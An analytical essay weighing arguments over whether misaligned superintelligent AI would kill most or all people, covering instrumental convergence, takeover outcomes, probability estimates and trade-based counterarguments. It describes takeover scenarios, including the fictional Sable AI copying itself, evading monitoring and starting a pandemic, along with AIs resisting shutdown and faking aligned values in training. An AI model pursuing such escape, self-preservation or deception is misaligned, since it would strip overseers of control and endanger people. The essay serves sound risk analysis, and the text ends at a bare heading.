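# Would misaligned AI kill most or all people by default?

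## What the claim says and what it depends on

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say they want to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and some aim well beyond that. Since the late 2000s, a small group of researchers has argued that such a system would probably kill everyone if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Expert opinion as a whole is much more divided. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into three camps. The first expects humanity to lose control of very advanced AI and then die out or fall permanently under its power. The second expects whoever builds it first to keep control and dominate everyone else. The third expects AI to take over a lot of work without upending civilisation.

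A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The claim that misaligned AI would kill most or all people is mainly about misaligned superintelligence, which nobody has built.

### Where the argument came from

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, defend itself and gather resources, whatever its designers wanted. In a March 2008 talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It would also try to get more energy, matter and computing hardware to help it play more chess, and its goal would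 give it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It means that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) explains a final goal as one that everything else the agent does serves. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have no drive to file a tax return but file one anyway to stay out of trouble.

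Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system can use in pursuit of any goal. He can grant that a fully rational mind would see that counting sand is pointless, because a machine could lack that kind of insight and still plan better than any human.

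The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible, so someone can accept it and still expect ordinary training to give real AIs fairly decent goals. Instrumental convergence also has limits. Bostrom allowed that an agent surrounded by rivals of similar strength may not find it worthwhile to grab resources, and that nobody yet understands these strategic complications well. He concluded that a superintelligence with the final goal of calculating digits of pi might cooperate with people while that yielded more digits, but would turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying the human species. He presented this as a danger to take seriously and put no probability on it. He set out the same two theses at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

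Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent two decades on the technical problem of giving AI systems the right goals. He also wrote the most quoted line in this debate, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". In April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because survival was out of reach. In 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that everyone would die if AI development went ahead. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which shows that the worry had spread far beyond MIRI, though the statement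 doesn't include any odds.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), an introduction to a video about the book, notes that the book drew praise, including from the former US central banker Ben Bernanke, and many negative reviews. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, called the central thesis unproven. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), accepted much of the argument but disputed how many people would die.

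### The strong claim, weaker ones, and the word "default"

The book's thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted by Kraus). Someone who expects governments to ban such systems, or expects much better techniques to arrive first, can accept this conditional and still think extinction unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take much comfort from that, because they think somebody will predictably build superintelligence at some point, and they want an international treaty to prevent it. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

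Some weaker claims are worded similarly. One is that billions of people would die. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took roughly this view in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), where he called billions of deaths a reasonably likely result of an AI takeover, with a probability closer to 50% than 99%. Another is that extinction is the most likely single outcome, which can be true even if extinction probably wouldn't happen. It would be true, for example, if extinction had a 35% chance and four other outcomes split the remaining 65% equally.

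Labels can blur these claims together. Amadori and colleagues also apply the term "extinction doctrine" to forecasts in which civilisation collapses or people live on in permanent subjugation. They defend the label by arguing that extinction is the most common prediction in that camp and that the other outcomes are about as grave and irreversible. That's reasonable for classifying opinions, but it means that someone counted in the camp may not expect extinction.

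"Default" causes more trouble. At its core the word means what is most likely if nobody does anything specific to prevent it, and authors differ over what would count as doing something:

- For Omohundro, the default concerns the design of a system. His drives are tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so careful engineering might remove them.
- For MIRI, extinction is the default unless governments step in to halt development. The safety work that AI companies already do is part of the default, because MIRI thinks it will fail.
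- Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, call losing control "the default" if people let AI systems improve AI systems at full throttle. Their sentence is about control, and leaves open how many people die.
- For Redwood Research, industrial expansion by AIs that already hold all power would kill humans by default, meaning before one asks whether those AIs have any reason to keep people alive.

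MIRI also calls the pursuit of resources and control a "default endpoint" for many different paths that AI development could take, a use of "default" that has nothing to do with prevention. The book's online supplement adds, in *Resources for Part II*, that any one detailed story of the future is very unlikely, but the outcome can be easier to predict than the route.

What people mean when they call extinction the default depends on how much effort they assume goes into preventing it. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), MIRI thinks the gains one could plausibly hope for in corporate responsibility, regulation and research are orders of magnitude too weak to matter. Someone who thinks those gains might well be enough could agree with MIRI about a world that makes no effort at all, but disagree sharply about the actual world.

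### From a caught failure to extinction

An AI can turn out misaligned without killing anyone. The possible results run roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Who holds power afterwards | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contained failure | Humans | None or few |
| Failed takeover attempt | Humans | From a few to many millions |
| Disempowerment with few deaths | AIs | Few |
| Death of most people | Usually AIs | Billions, with survivors |
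| Extinction | AIs, or nobody | Everyone |

Disempowerment means humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. A mass-casualty outcome kills millions of people or more, so a failed attempt to disempower humans can also be one.

Takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans, separates the upper rows from the lower ones. Redwood Research doesn't count power that the AIs got through payment or trade in which they largely kept their side of the deal. The book illustrates takeover with a fictional AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable steals a copy of itself, runs that copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with its own power plants. In this story, a great many people die before the takeover is complete.

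Kraus points to places where the same story might have ended as a contained failure. Sable's developers could have become alarmed when it began reasoning in a language their tools could not interpret. Better security could have stopped it from copying itself, and stricter laboratories could have stopped the plague. An AI that got past only some of these barriers might fail but still kill many people. Redwood Research expects this outcome to be more likely if there are many separate rogue AIs, because only one of them would need to gain from something like a pandemic.

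AIs could disempower humanity but kill few people if they gave even slight weight to human survival. They might then ruin the planet's surface with their industry and keep people alive in shelters. Disempowerment with few deaths could also happen without a seizure of power. In some of the accounts that Amadori and colleagues collect, companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit, under pressure from competitors who are doing the same, until people can no longer take those decisions back.

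It is also not entirely clear what counts as death. Redwood Research counts it as death if an AI rewires someone into a drastically different person without consent, or scans their brain and runs a digital copy against their wishes, but not if the person agrees to the copy. It counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. Soares would not call it survival if an AI replaced humanity with an optimised imitation. Some of the disagreement over death tolls therefore comes from definitions, though I doubt that settling them would do much to narrow a gap like the one between MIRI and Redwood.

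### Two probabilities, multiplied

"How many people would die if misaligned AI took over?" is a conditional question. "How likely is misaligned AI to kill huge numbers of people?" is an unconditional one, and the answer depends on how likely a takeover is in the first place. Since a takeover either happens or doesn't, the two fit together exactly:

P(mass death) = P(takeover) × P(mass death given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(mass death from misaligned AI given no takeover)

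Mass death here means a mass-casualty outcome that misaligned AI causes. Take some invented numbers, which are nobody's estimate. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance, mass death follows a takeover 60% of the time, and misaligned AI kills millions in 5% of the cases where no takeover happens. Then

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

A quarter of this 16% comes from futures in which humans stay in charge. If the question is instead about extinction, and extinction follows a takeover 25% of the time, the probability is about 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. Futures without a takeover add almost nothing to this figure, because an AI that had killed everyone would normally hold all the power. The same imaginary forecaster could therefore truthfully answer a question about "AI doom" with 20%, 16% or 5%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover, mass death or extinction.

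Forecasters can also agree on the total while disagreeing deeply about its parts. Leaving aside futures without a takeover, a forecaster who puts the chance of takeover at 15% and the chance of mass death after it at 90% arrives at 13.5%, and so does one who puts them at 45% and 30%. By the same formula, MIRI's figure of more than 90% for extinction requires the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction given takeover to each exceed 90%, because neither can be greater than 100%.

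Critics tend to dispute either the chance of an AI takeover or what would follow one. Kraus considers three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. All three bear mainly on the chance of takeover. Greenblatt and Christiano focus on what follows a takeover, where the main issue is whether the AI would be indifferent, meaning that it gives no weight at all to whether humans live. Both kinds of objection lower the overall probability that AI kills most or all people, but each needs its own evidence.

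### Why some people care about the difference and others don't

Greenblatt thinks it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he also thinks this question should change few decisions. He writes in Redwood Research's notes that humans would lose control of the future whether a takeover killed 25% of people in expectation or 90%, and that the future would probably be much worse as a result. Christiano likewise considers a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation as well as whether it survives.

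In the *But why would the AI kill us?* thread, Soares says his main concern is what becomes of the reachable universe (the "cosmic endowment"). Compared with that, he says, it doesn't much matter whether the last humans end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He adds that he hasn't thought much about which of these is most likely, and that his post argues only that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them.

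Another commenter in the thread objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death is not nearly certain, it is wrong to frighten people by saying that it is, much as climate activists would be wrong to say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He thinks every plausible future after such a failure includes something he would squarely call death, and he suspects that people would care about more than themselves and those close to them if they thought it over.

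The objection still has force. Someone who considers the loss of the future worse than the loss of life should still give the public an accurate forecast of both, especially when the book's title includes "everyone dies". The distinction also affects which safety measures seem worthwhile. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Better defence against engineered pandemics might be one. Such a measure could be worth a great deal to someone who counts lives, but little to someone who counts only the long-run future, unless it also helps humans keep control.

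## Why an AI that does not care about people might kill them

A common response to Yudkowsky and Soares is to ask why a superintelligence would kill anyone. The universe is enormous and people would be no match for it, so it could go elsewhere and leave them alone. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to answer this. He and Yudkowsky make many of the same points in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the pursuit of survival and resources to stopping for fuel, which almost every driver has to do whatever the destination.

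### The argument as six premises

Spelled out in full, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. The AI is wholly indifferent to whether humans live.
2. It optimises, meaning that it chooses actions by how far they push the world towards its goals, even in situations unlike any it has met before.
3. At least one of its goals is open-ended, so more resources, time or security would always let it do better.
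4. It can take what it wants from humans, and win any fight over it, at a cost smaller than the gain.
5. Keeping people alive, even in confinement, would cost it something.
6. Living people are worth less to it than whatever it could put in their place.

If all six premises are true, the AI can best achieve its goals in a world without people, and those goals give it no reason to avoid bringing about that world. Premise 5 is stronger than it looks, because any one of three separate reasons is enough to support it.

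Soares assumes premise 1 in his post, though he also believes it. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. *Its Favorite Things*, another page of the supplement, gives two central replies to people who hope superintelligence will turn out well. The first is that it is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and the second is premise 6, that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

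### What people cost an AI that has no use for them

An AI might kill living things to burn them for the energy they store. Soares writes that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. If it's right, burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight over the same area, and the AI could do it only once. That is very little energy for an AI that could run on solar power for millions of years. But Soares thinks even a small speed-up could matter to an AI that wants to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The energy motive therefore depends heavily on premise 3, since gaining ten days would matter little to an AI with more modest plans.

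Sceptics often reply that there is far more energy elsewhere, but Soares answers that an indifferent AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere. Harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile as long as it holds more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI surrounds the sun with collectors or takes it apart, the Earth freezes whether or not the AI has any use for the people on it.

An AI might also kill people because they could build a rival. Soares grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but a humanity that has just built one could build another, which might force the first to share the universe or might destroy it. He thinks killing people would be easier than the alternatives he considers, such as watching everybody closely enough to catch every attempt at a rival AI, even when clever people try to hide it, or building everything to withstand whatever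 superintelligence humans produced next. In *Instrumental Convergence*, he and Yudkowsky add that the AI doesn't control when people might build a rival, so it might act before it was fully ready.

This reasoning supports disempowerment more directly than death. In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that powerful AIs with ambitious unintended aims would probably try to defeat humanity, but he counts merely "containing" people as defeating them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might become so strong that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it, though they note that this may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes substantial resources. An AI that strong would have little to fear from a few guarded settlements without computers. The threat of a rival therefore gives an AI the most reason to kill people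 when it can already defeat humanity but can't yet easily withstand one.

It could also kill people without intending to. If an AI wants the most powerful technology physics allows, and prefers fast plans because they leave less time for something to go wrong, it has reason to expand its industry as quickly as it can. Factories, mines and power plants would spread over land that people farm and live on. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, so an economy that kept doubling its energy use on Earth would eventually make the planet too hot for people, even if it burned no fossil fuels. To prevent this, the AI would have to slow down or move its industry elsewhere, and under Premise 1 it has no reason to do either.

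This mechanism seems the most plausible of the three for a very powerful AI, because it doesn't require people to be worth harvesting or able to fight back. It also depends most obviously on the AI being exactly indifferent to people. Suppose an AI would lose a share *c* of its resources by sparing people, and would be willing to give up a share *w* to keep them alive. It spares them if *w* is bigger than *c*. If *w* is exactly zero, any loss at all is enough reason to kill everyone. But if *c* is tiny, as Christiano argued in reply to Soares, a tiny *w* would be enough to save them. The three mechanisms show that *c* is above zero but give little indication of how large it is.

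### Whether the AI would want that much

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who writes for the research project AI Impacts, looks for gaps in the standard case for AI catastrophe, and one of her objections is to premise 2. She grants that a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of outcomes, would usually seek control of nearly everything. Even harmless-looking goals can then conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be cubes could settle on red cubes, but not if each project might fail for lack of energy.

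No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser. Grace's spectrum of pseudo-agents has a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research and eventually building a vast mining empire. Systems near the thermostat's end might be able to do a great deal of useful work. For example, Grace imagines a household robot that consists of an enormous list of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North"). It could tidy a house reliably without ever searching for strange new ways to do it.

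Grace also doubts that customers would pay for systems at the far end of the spectrum. If maximisers cause havoc whenever their goals are slightly off, buyers have a reason to prefer less extreme systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Karnofsky instead assumes that developers will keep pushing their systems to be more autonomous and creative. In his example, one team uses AIs to build a wildly successful snack company, and a competitor responds by pushing its own AIs to be more aggressive. Training of this kind rewards a system for finding whatever gets the result. Since Grace wrote in 2022, companies have put a lot of work into agents that carry out long tasks, so Karnofsky's assumption now looks more plausible. But a system can be very good at long tasks without being close to a maximiser, and nobody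 knows how far along the spectrum the danger begins.

Some theorists think that capable systems would make their own preferences more consistent. Inconsistent preferences lead a system to make choices that are bad by its own standards, which gives it some reason to fix them. Grace accepts that this creates pressure towards consistency, but points out that nobody has measured the pressure and that attempted fixes can fail. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tried to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences would still be circular.

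Another problem, this time with premise 3, is that many goals have limits. Omohundro's chess robot wants as many games as it can get, but Grace describes a player who cares most about winning the current timed game, and who would be foolish to spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so she doubts that training AIs to care about the very distant future would be very profitable. An AI might also want only a fixed amount of something and be satisfied once it had that much.

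Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and only one of them has to be open-ended. If each of 500 goals independently had a 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on all of an AI's goals being modest. But the same calculation counts against premise 1, that the AI would not care about people. If each goal also had a 1% chance of including some concern for living people, the AI would almost certainly have some. Concern for living people may well be much less likely to arise than an open-ended desire for resources, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument to show that.

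Their other reply is that an AI that wanted only a hundred paperclips could still use extra resources to become more certain that it had them, or to guard them for longer. This shows that a modest goal can have large consequences in a strict maximiser. It is less convincing for any real system, which could easily treat 99.99% certainty as good enough.

### Whether taking over would be worth it

Grace's most practical objection is to premise 4. She wants romance, for example, and controlling the universe would probably help a little, but trying to gain that control would take far more effort than it was worth. The same is true of nearly every human goal. She agrees that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but questions whether it would be so much easier that a very unhelpful strategy would become obviously the best one. If not, a superintelligence trying to raise Amazon's market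 share might sell people far too much without ever finding that killing them was a good strategy.

Karnofsky similarly observes that he has never seen people who want to get rich start by conquering the world. He thinks this is because a human among humans doesn't have that option, whereas the AIs he has in mind would, and because many humans would also feel it was wrong. So for both writers the main question is how hard a takeover would be for an AI, and their guesses differ. Karnofsky calls his argument on this point reasonably convincing but weaker than the rest of his essay, and thinks that more detailed discussions also tend to be inconclusive.

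Grace then applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match everybody else's, they seek power, and they can do things no individual can. Yet few people expect a corporation to exterminate humanity. She concludes that the argument must rely on some difference between corporations and AIs, which its defenders ought to state. Two of the six premises supply that difference. A corporation doesn't satisfy premise 1, because it consists of people who care whether people live, and it doesn't satisfy premise 6, because it needs workers and customers. Her comparison doesn't defeat the argument in this form, but it shows how much the argument depends on those two premises.

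Grace argues against premise 1 that training might get an AI's values roughly right. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that people leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from a lot of data tend to make smaller errors. For example, AI-generated pictures of faces very rarely lack a nose. She admits an important exception, which is that a system could work out that it was in training and fake the intended values, while its real values could be almost anything. She concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about, but she can't see why anyone would think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

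### Trade and compromise

Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would trade with humans. Grace (2023) thinks humans would benefit from trading with ants if the two could communicate. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase off other insects, or leave people's kitchens when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, well below what a human cleaner would charge. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the wages to them, but an AI could explain both to a human.

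This objection to premise 6 has a more general version in economics, called comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AI can do either 1,000 software fixes or 100 repairs, and a person can do either one fix or ten repairs. The AI is better at both. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the AI could do ten fixes, while the person could do only a tenth of a fix. If they trade ten fixes for ten repairs, the AI gets the ten repairs in the time it would need to do one itself, and the person gets ten fixes for a day's work instead of one. Econlib, an economics website, applies this reasoning to jobs and argues that people will keep a role because their time is scarce in a different way from an AI's computing power.

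The theorem compares trading with a situation in which each side works alone and keeps what it owns. It doesn't cover the possibility that one side takes the other's property. Suppose the land and energy that keep this person alive could instead power a machine that does fifty repairs a day without needing to be paid. The AI would then do better by replacing the person. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would do better by replacing everybody, because humans are probably not the best possible trading partners and it could rearrange their atoms into better ones. The economist Noah Smith expects comparative advantage to keep people employed, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes that he allows it might not if people and AIs had to compete for something scarce, such as energy.

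Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, which would make people less useful to them than talking ants would be to humans. But she adds that this needn't happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, and people might still have niche uses for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly imagine a period when an AI relies on hired humans until it has its own supply chains. Trade can protect people while it lasts, but their fate afterwards depends on whether they used the time to secure some other protection.

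Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks AIs are more likely to reach a settlement with humans than to wipe them out, though he doesn't rule out extinction. His argument doesn't depend on people being useful to AIs. War destroys things, so two rational sides can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He names three situations in which rational sides go to war anyway: they are uncertain about each other's strength, they can't trust each other to keep a promise, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these between humans and AIs.

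Suppose everything that the AI and humans could fight over is worth 100. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 5 by fighting, the AI can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from war and humans can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Any deal that leaves humans with between 5 and 15 is better for both sides than war. Now suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1 by fighting. It can expect 99.8 from war, so it will never agree to leave humans more than 0.2. If people need 1 to stay alive, the AI will not accept any deal that lets them survive.

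So Barnett may be right that settlement beats war, but people could still die under the terms of the settlement. He also understates how hard it would be to trust the AI's promises. An AI that gets stronger each year has less reason each year to honour a deal it made when it was weaker, and humans who saw this coming might prefer to fight early. Both sides would benefit from some way to hold the AI to the deal, perhaps by giving people the power to destroy something it values if it breaks its word. It isn't clear that this would keep working against an AI much cleverer than they are.

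### Horses, cows and other species

Soares notes that horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are around because people like them. Cows have done better, he argues, partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. He thinks cattle numbers might also collapse if laboratory-grown meat succeeds.

The example of horses is weaker evidence than it seems, and the claim about cattle is only a prediction. People breed working animals for a purpose and can breed fewer when that purpose goes away. Humans don't need an AI to breed them, so a fall in demand for human labour wouldn't be enough to make them die out. They would carry on unless something killed them or took away what they live on, and the argument relies on premise 5 to show that this would happen.

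The analogies better illustrate what happens when premise 1 fails. Horses survived after they stopped being useful because some people were fond of them, as Soares says. He agrees that an AI wouldn't kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy anything it could make out of them. Humans also differ from horses in ways that could make an AI either more or less likely to spare them. They can sign contracts and threaten damage, but they can also build a rival AI.

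Some critics look at relations between a wider range of species and find them fairly encouraging. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. Humans have good reason to look after bees, mostly avoid jellyfish, and hardly ever think about plankton. On this view, greater power doesn't make extermination more likely, because it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier.

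That last step is doubtful. A stronger party will choose whichever option has become easiest, and its options may not all become easier at the same rate. The examples are also a biased sample, since they exclude species that humans wiped out. Bees are useful because people have no good substitute for them, and under premise 6 humans would lose that protection. Being ignored is safe only if the other party stays out of your habitat, since people rarely bear ill will towards the rainforest species they destroy. The animal cases refute the idea that the powerful always kill the weak, but Soares's argument doesn't require a claim that strong.

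### Several AIs instead of one

The argument so far assumes a single AI facing humanity. With several AIs of similar strength, premise 4 is harder to satisfy, because an AI that attacked humans might make itself vulnerable to its rivals. Bostrom made this point in 2012. Each AI might do better under a system of laws that protected its property from the others, and those laws could protect people too.

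The motive to prevent new rivals also weakens as the number of AIs grows. Suppose AIs of equal strength split everything evenly. If humans built one more, an AI that had ruled alone would lose half of what it had, while each of a hundred AIs would lose about 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a coalition which had already divided up the universe still wouldn't want newcomers, but each member would have much less at stake than a lone AI would.

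Karnofsky says that counting on AIs to keep each other in check would make him very nervous. AIs from different companies might end up with similar aims because the companies train them in similar ways. Even AIs with quite different aims could join forces against humans and divide the world afterwards. He thinks they might find it easier to check and enforce agreements with each other than with people, and that humans would be hard to include in a bargain about radically reshaping the world. If he's right, the group behaves like a single AI for premise 4.

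Rivalry between AIs makes people more likely to die as a side effect. A lone AI could build its industry slowly, but an AI in a race could lose its whole share by falling a few days behind, and wars between AIs could kill people who had no part in them. But premise 1 would then have to hold for every AI with enough influence to matter. If one of them cared even slightly about people, it could offer the others something in exchange for leaving people alone, or protect some people itself. This is more likely if the AIs differ from one another, since AIs that had similar training might all be indifferent.

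People who expect law to protect humans from AIs compare future humans to pensioners. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones arrived, so older models might defend the property of everyone obsolete, including humans. But AIs wouldn't expect to become human the way young people expect to become old, so they could protect older AIs and leave people out. Whether they would depends on how much they would give up by including humans, and on whether an exception for humans would make any of the AIs feel less safe.

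## Predicting the endpoint without predicting the path

Nobody can say what a misaligned superintelligence would want, when somebody might build one, or how it would defeat humanity. This uncertainty seems like a good reason not to be confident that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply at the start of their book that some predictions are hard and others are easy, and that good forecasters know the difference. They think it is hard to say when a technology will arrive, but fairly easy to say that somebody will eventually build what physics allows. They count humanity's fate after superintelligence among the easy predictions, at least for someone with enough background knowledge who reasons carefully.

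In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two of their examples. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows how you'll choose your numbers or which numbers will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will have melted.

These examples suggest the simplicity-of-outcome heuristic: an endpoint that is simple to describe and reachable by many paths is more likely than one that needs many specific conditions. Jack Rabuck used something like it to explain why Yudkowsky and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept talking past each other in a four-hour interview. Patel repeatedly called the prediction of extinction "wild", which Rabuck took to mean both bad and complex. Patel thought extinction required a series of events, so preventing any one of them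 would save everyone. Yudkowsky thought it was survival that required such a series. Because he expected most paths to end in extinction, he could decline to predict the path without contradicting himself. Each man therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and had to provide the extraordinary evidence.

Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, quoted Rabuck in a 2023 list of his main reasons for worry. He also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks most outcomes are existentially bad by his values once the intelligence and optimisation that matter are no longer human. Mowshowitz says one can reject many of the detailed assumptions and still see this. But an outcome can be existentially bad by his values even if nobody dies. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) similarly describes the book's one easy call as the prediction that people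 will lose control of superhuman AI. Loss of control is easier to predict than extinction because it includes outcomes in which people survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to build the heuristic into their story about Sable. They explain in *One Extinction Scenario* that they gave several options at various points to show that the story ends badly whichever one it takes. This guards against reading the story as a forecast, but it isn't much evidence that branches that end well are rare, because they chose which branches to include.

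### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger offers a thought experiment that doesn't depend on any particular story about how events unfold. Someone draws a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some formal language. They know only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain that runs at high speed). He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

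The weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many possible plans, and any equal probability above zero would add up to more than 1. Bensinger doesn't give a formula, but the usual solution is to write plans in binary code and give a plan of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. (No complete plan in the code can be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.) Each extra bit halves the weight, so a plan ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much weight. You then discard the plans that wouldn't produce a fast brain emulation and scale up the remaining weights until they add up to 1.

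Bensinger has three reasons to expect the surviving plans to be deadly. First, inventing fast brain emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The other two reasons come from applying instrumental convergence to plans instead of agents. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. He thinks a plan can be dangerous even if whatever wrote it isn't self-aware and doesn't hate humans.

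The weighting could make his conclusion stronger. Suppose an instruction to leave people unharmed adds 20 bits to a plan, which is a very low estimate because "unharmed" is hard to define. The plan then gets about a millionth of the weight it would have without the instruction. But this only matters if the plan without the instruction would kill people, and instructions for fighting humanity also add bits. A plan that has to spell out how to seize power stations and defeat armies would get less weight than a shorter one that just sends the design for a brain emulator to a laboratory that wants to build one.

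That peaceful plan would have to contain the design, which could be very long. A program that searches for a design and uses whatever it finds along the way might be much shorter, and Bensinger's reasoning about resources applies most directly to such a program. A plan's length also depends on the language it is written in. Translating plans from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily be larger than the length of the instruction to spare people. Bensinger's guess about the average plan may well be right, but nobody has calculated it, and the thought experiment doesn't show whether it is.

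The argument also requires real AI to resemble the random sample of plans. Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. People are used to plans that are weak or that come from human brains with a lot of shared machinery, he says, and future AI may have neither safeguard. He doesn't think training a system to imitate people would solve this, because a system can predict humans without being like one, just as it can model clouds without being like a cloud.

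Developers train AI systems on human writing and then repeatedly adjust them towards behaviour that people approve of, rather than drawing them at random from a list weighted by length. Imitation doesn't guarantee human motives, but this training could leave a system's plans far from the average plan in Bensinger's space, even if the system doesn't think like a person. The argument that most possible goals would be bad for humans also needs a link between the possible goals and the ones training produces.

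One reader objected that a hunter-gatherer might have thought something as complicated as a modern airline could only come from enslaving huge numbers of people and killing anyone who got in the way. Airlines do show that a civilisation can achieve very difficult things without killing everyone. But people with human motives built them, and airlines needed living staff and passengers. Bensinger can accept the example as what he would expect from human planners, so it is weak evidence about whether AI would plan in the same way.

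### When a simple endpoint is a likely one

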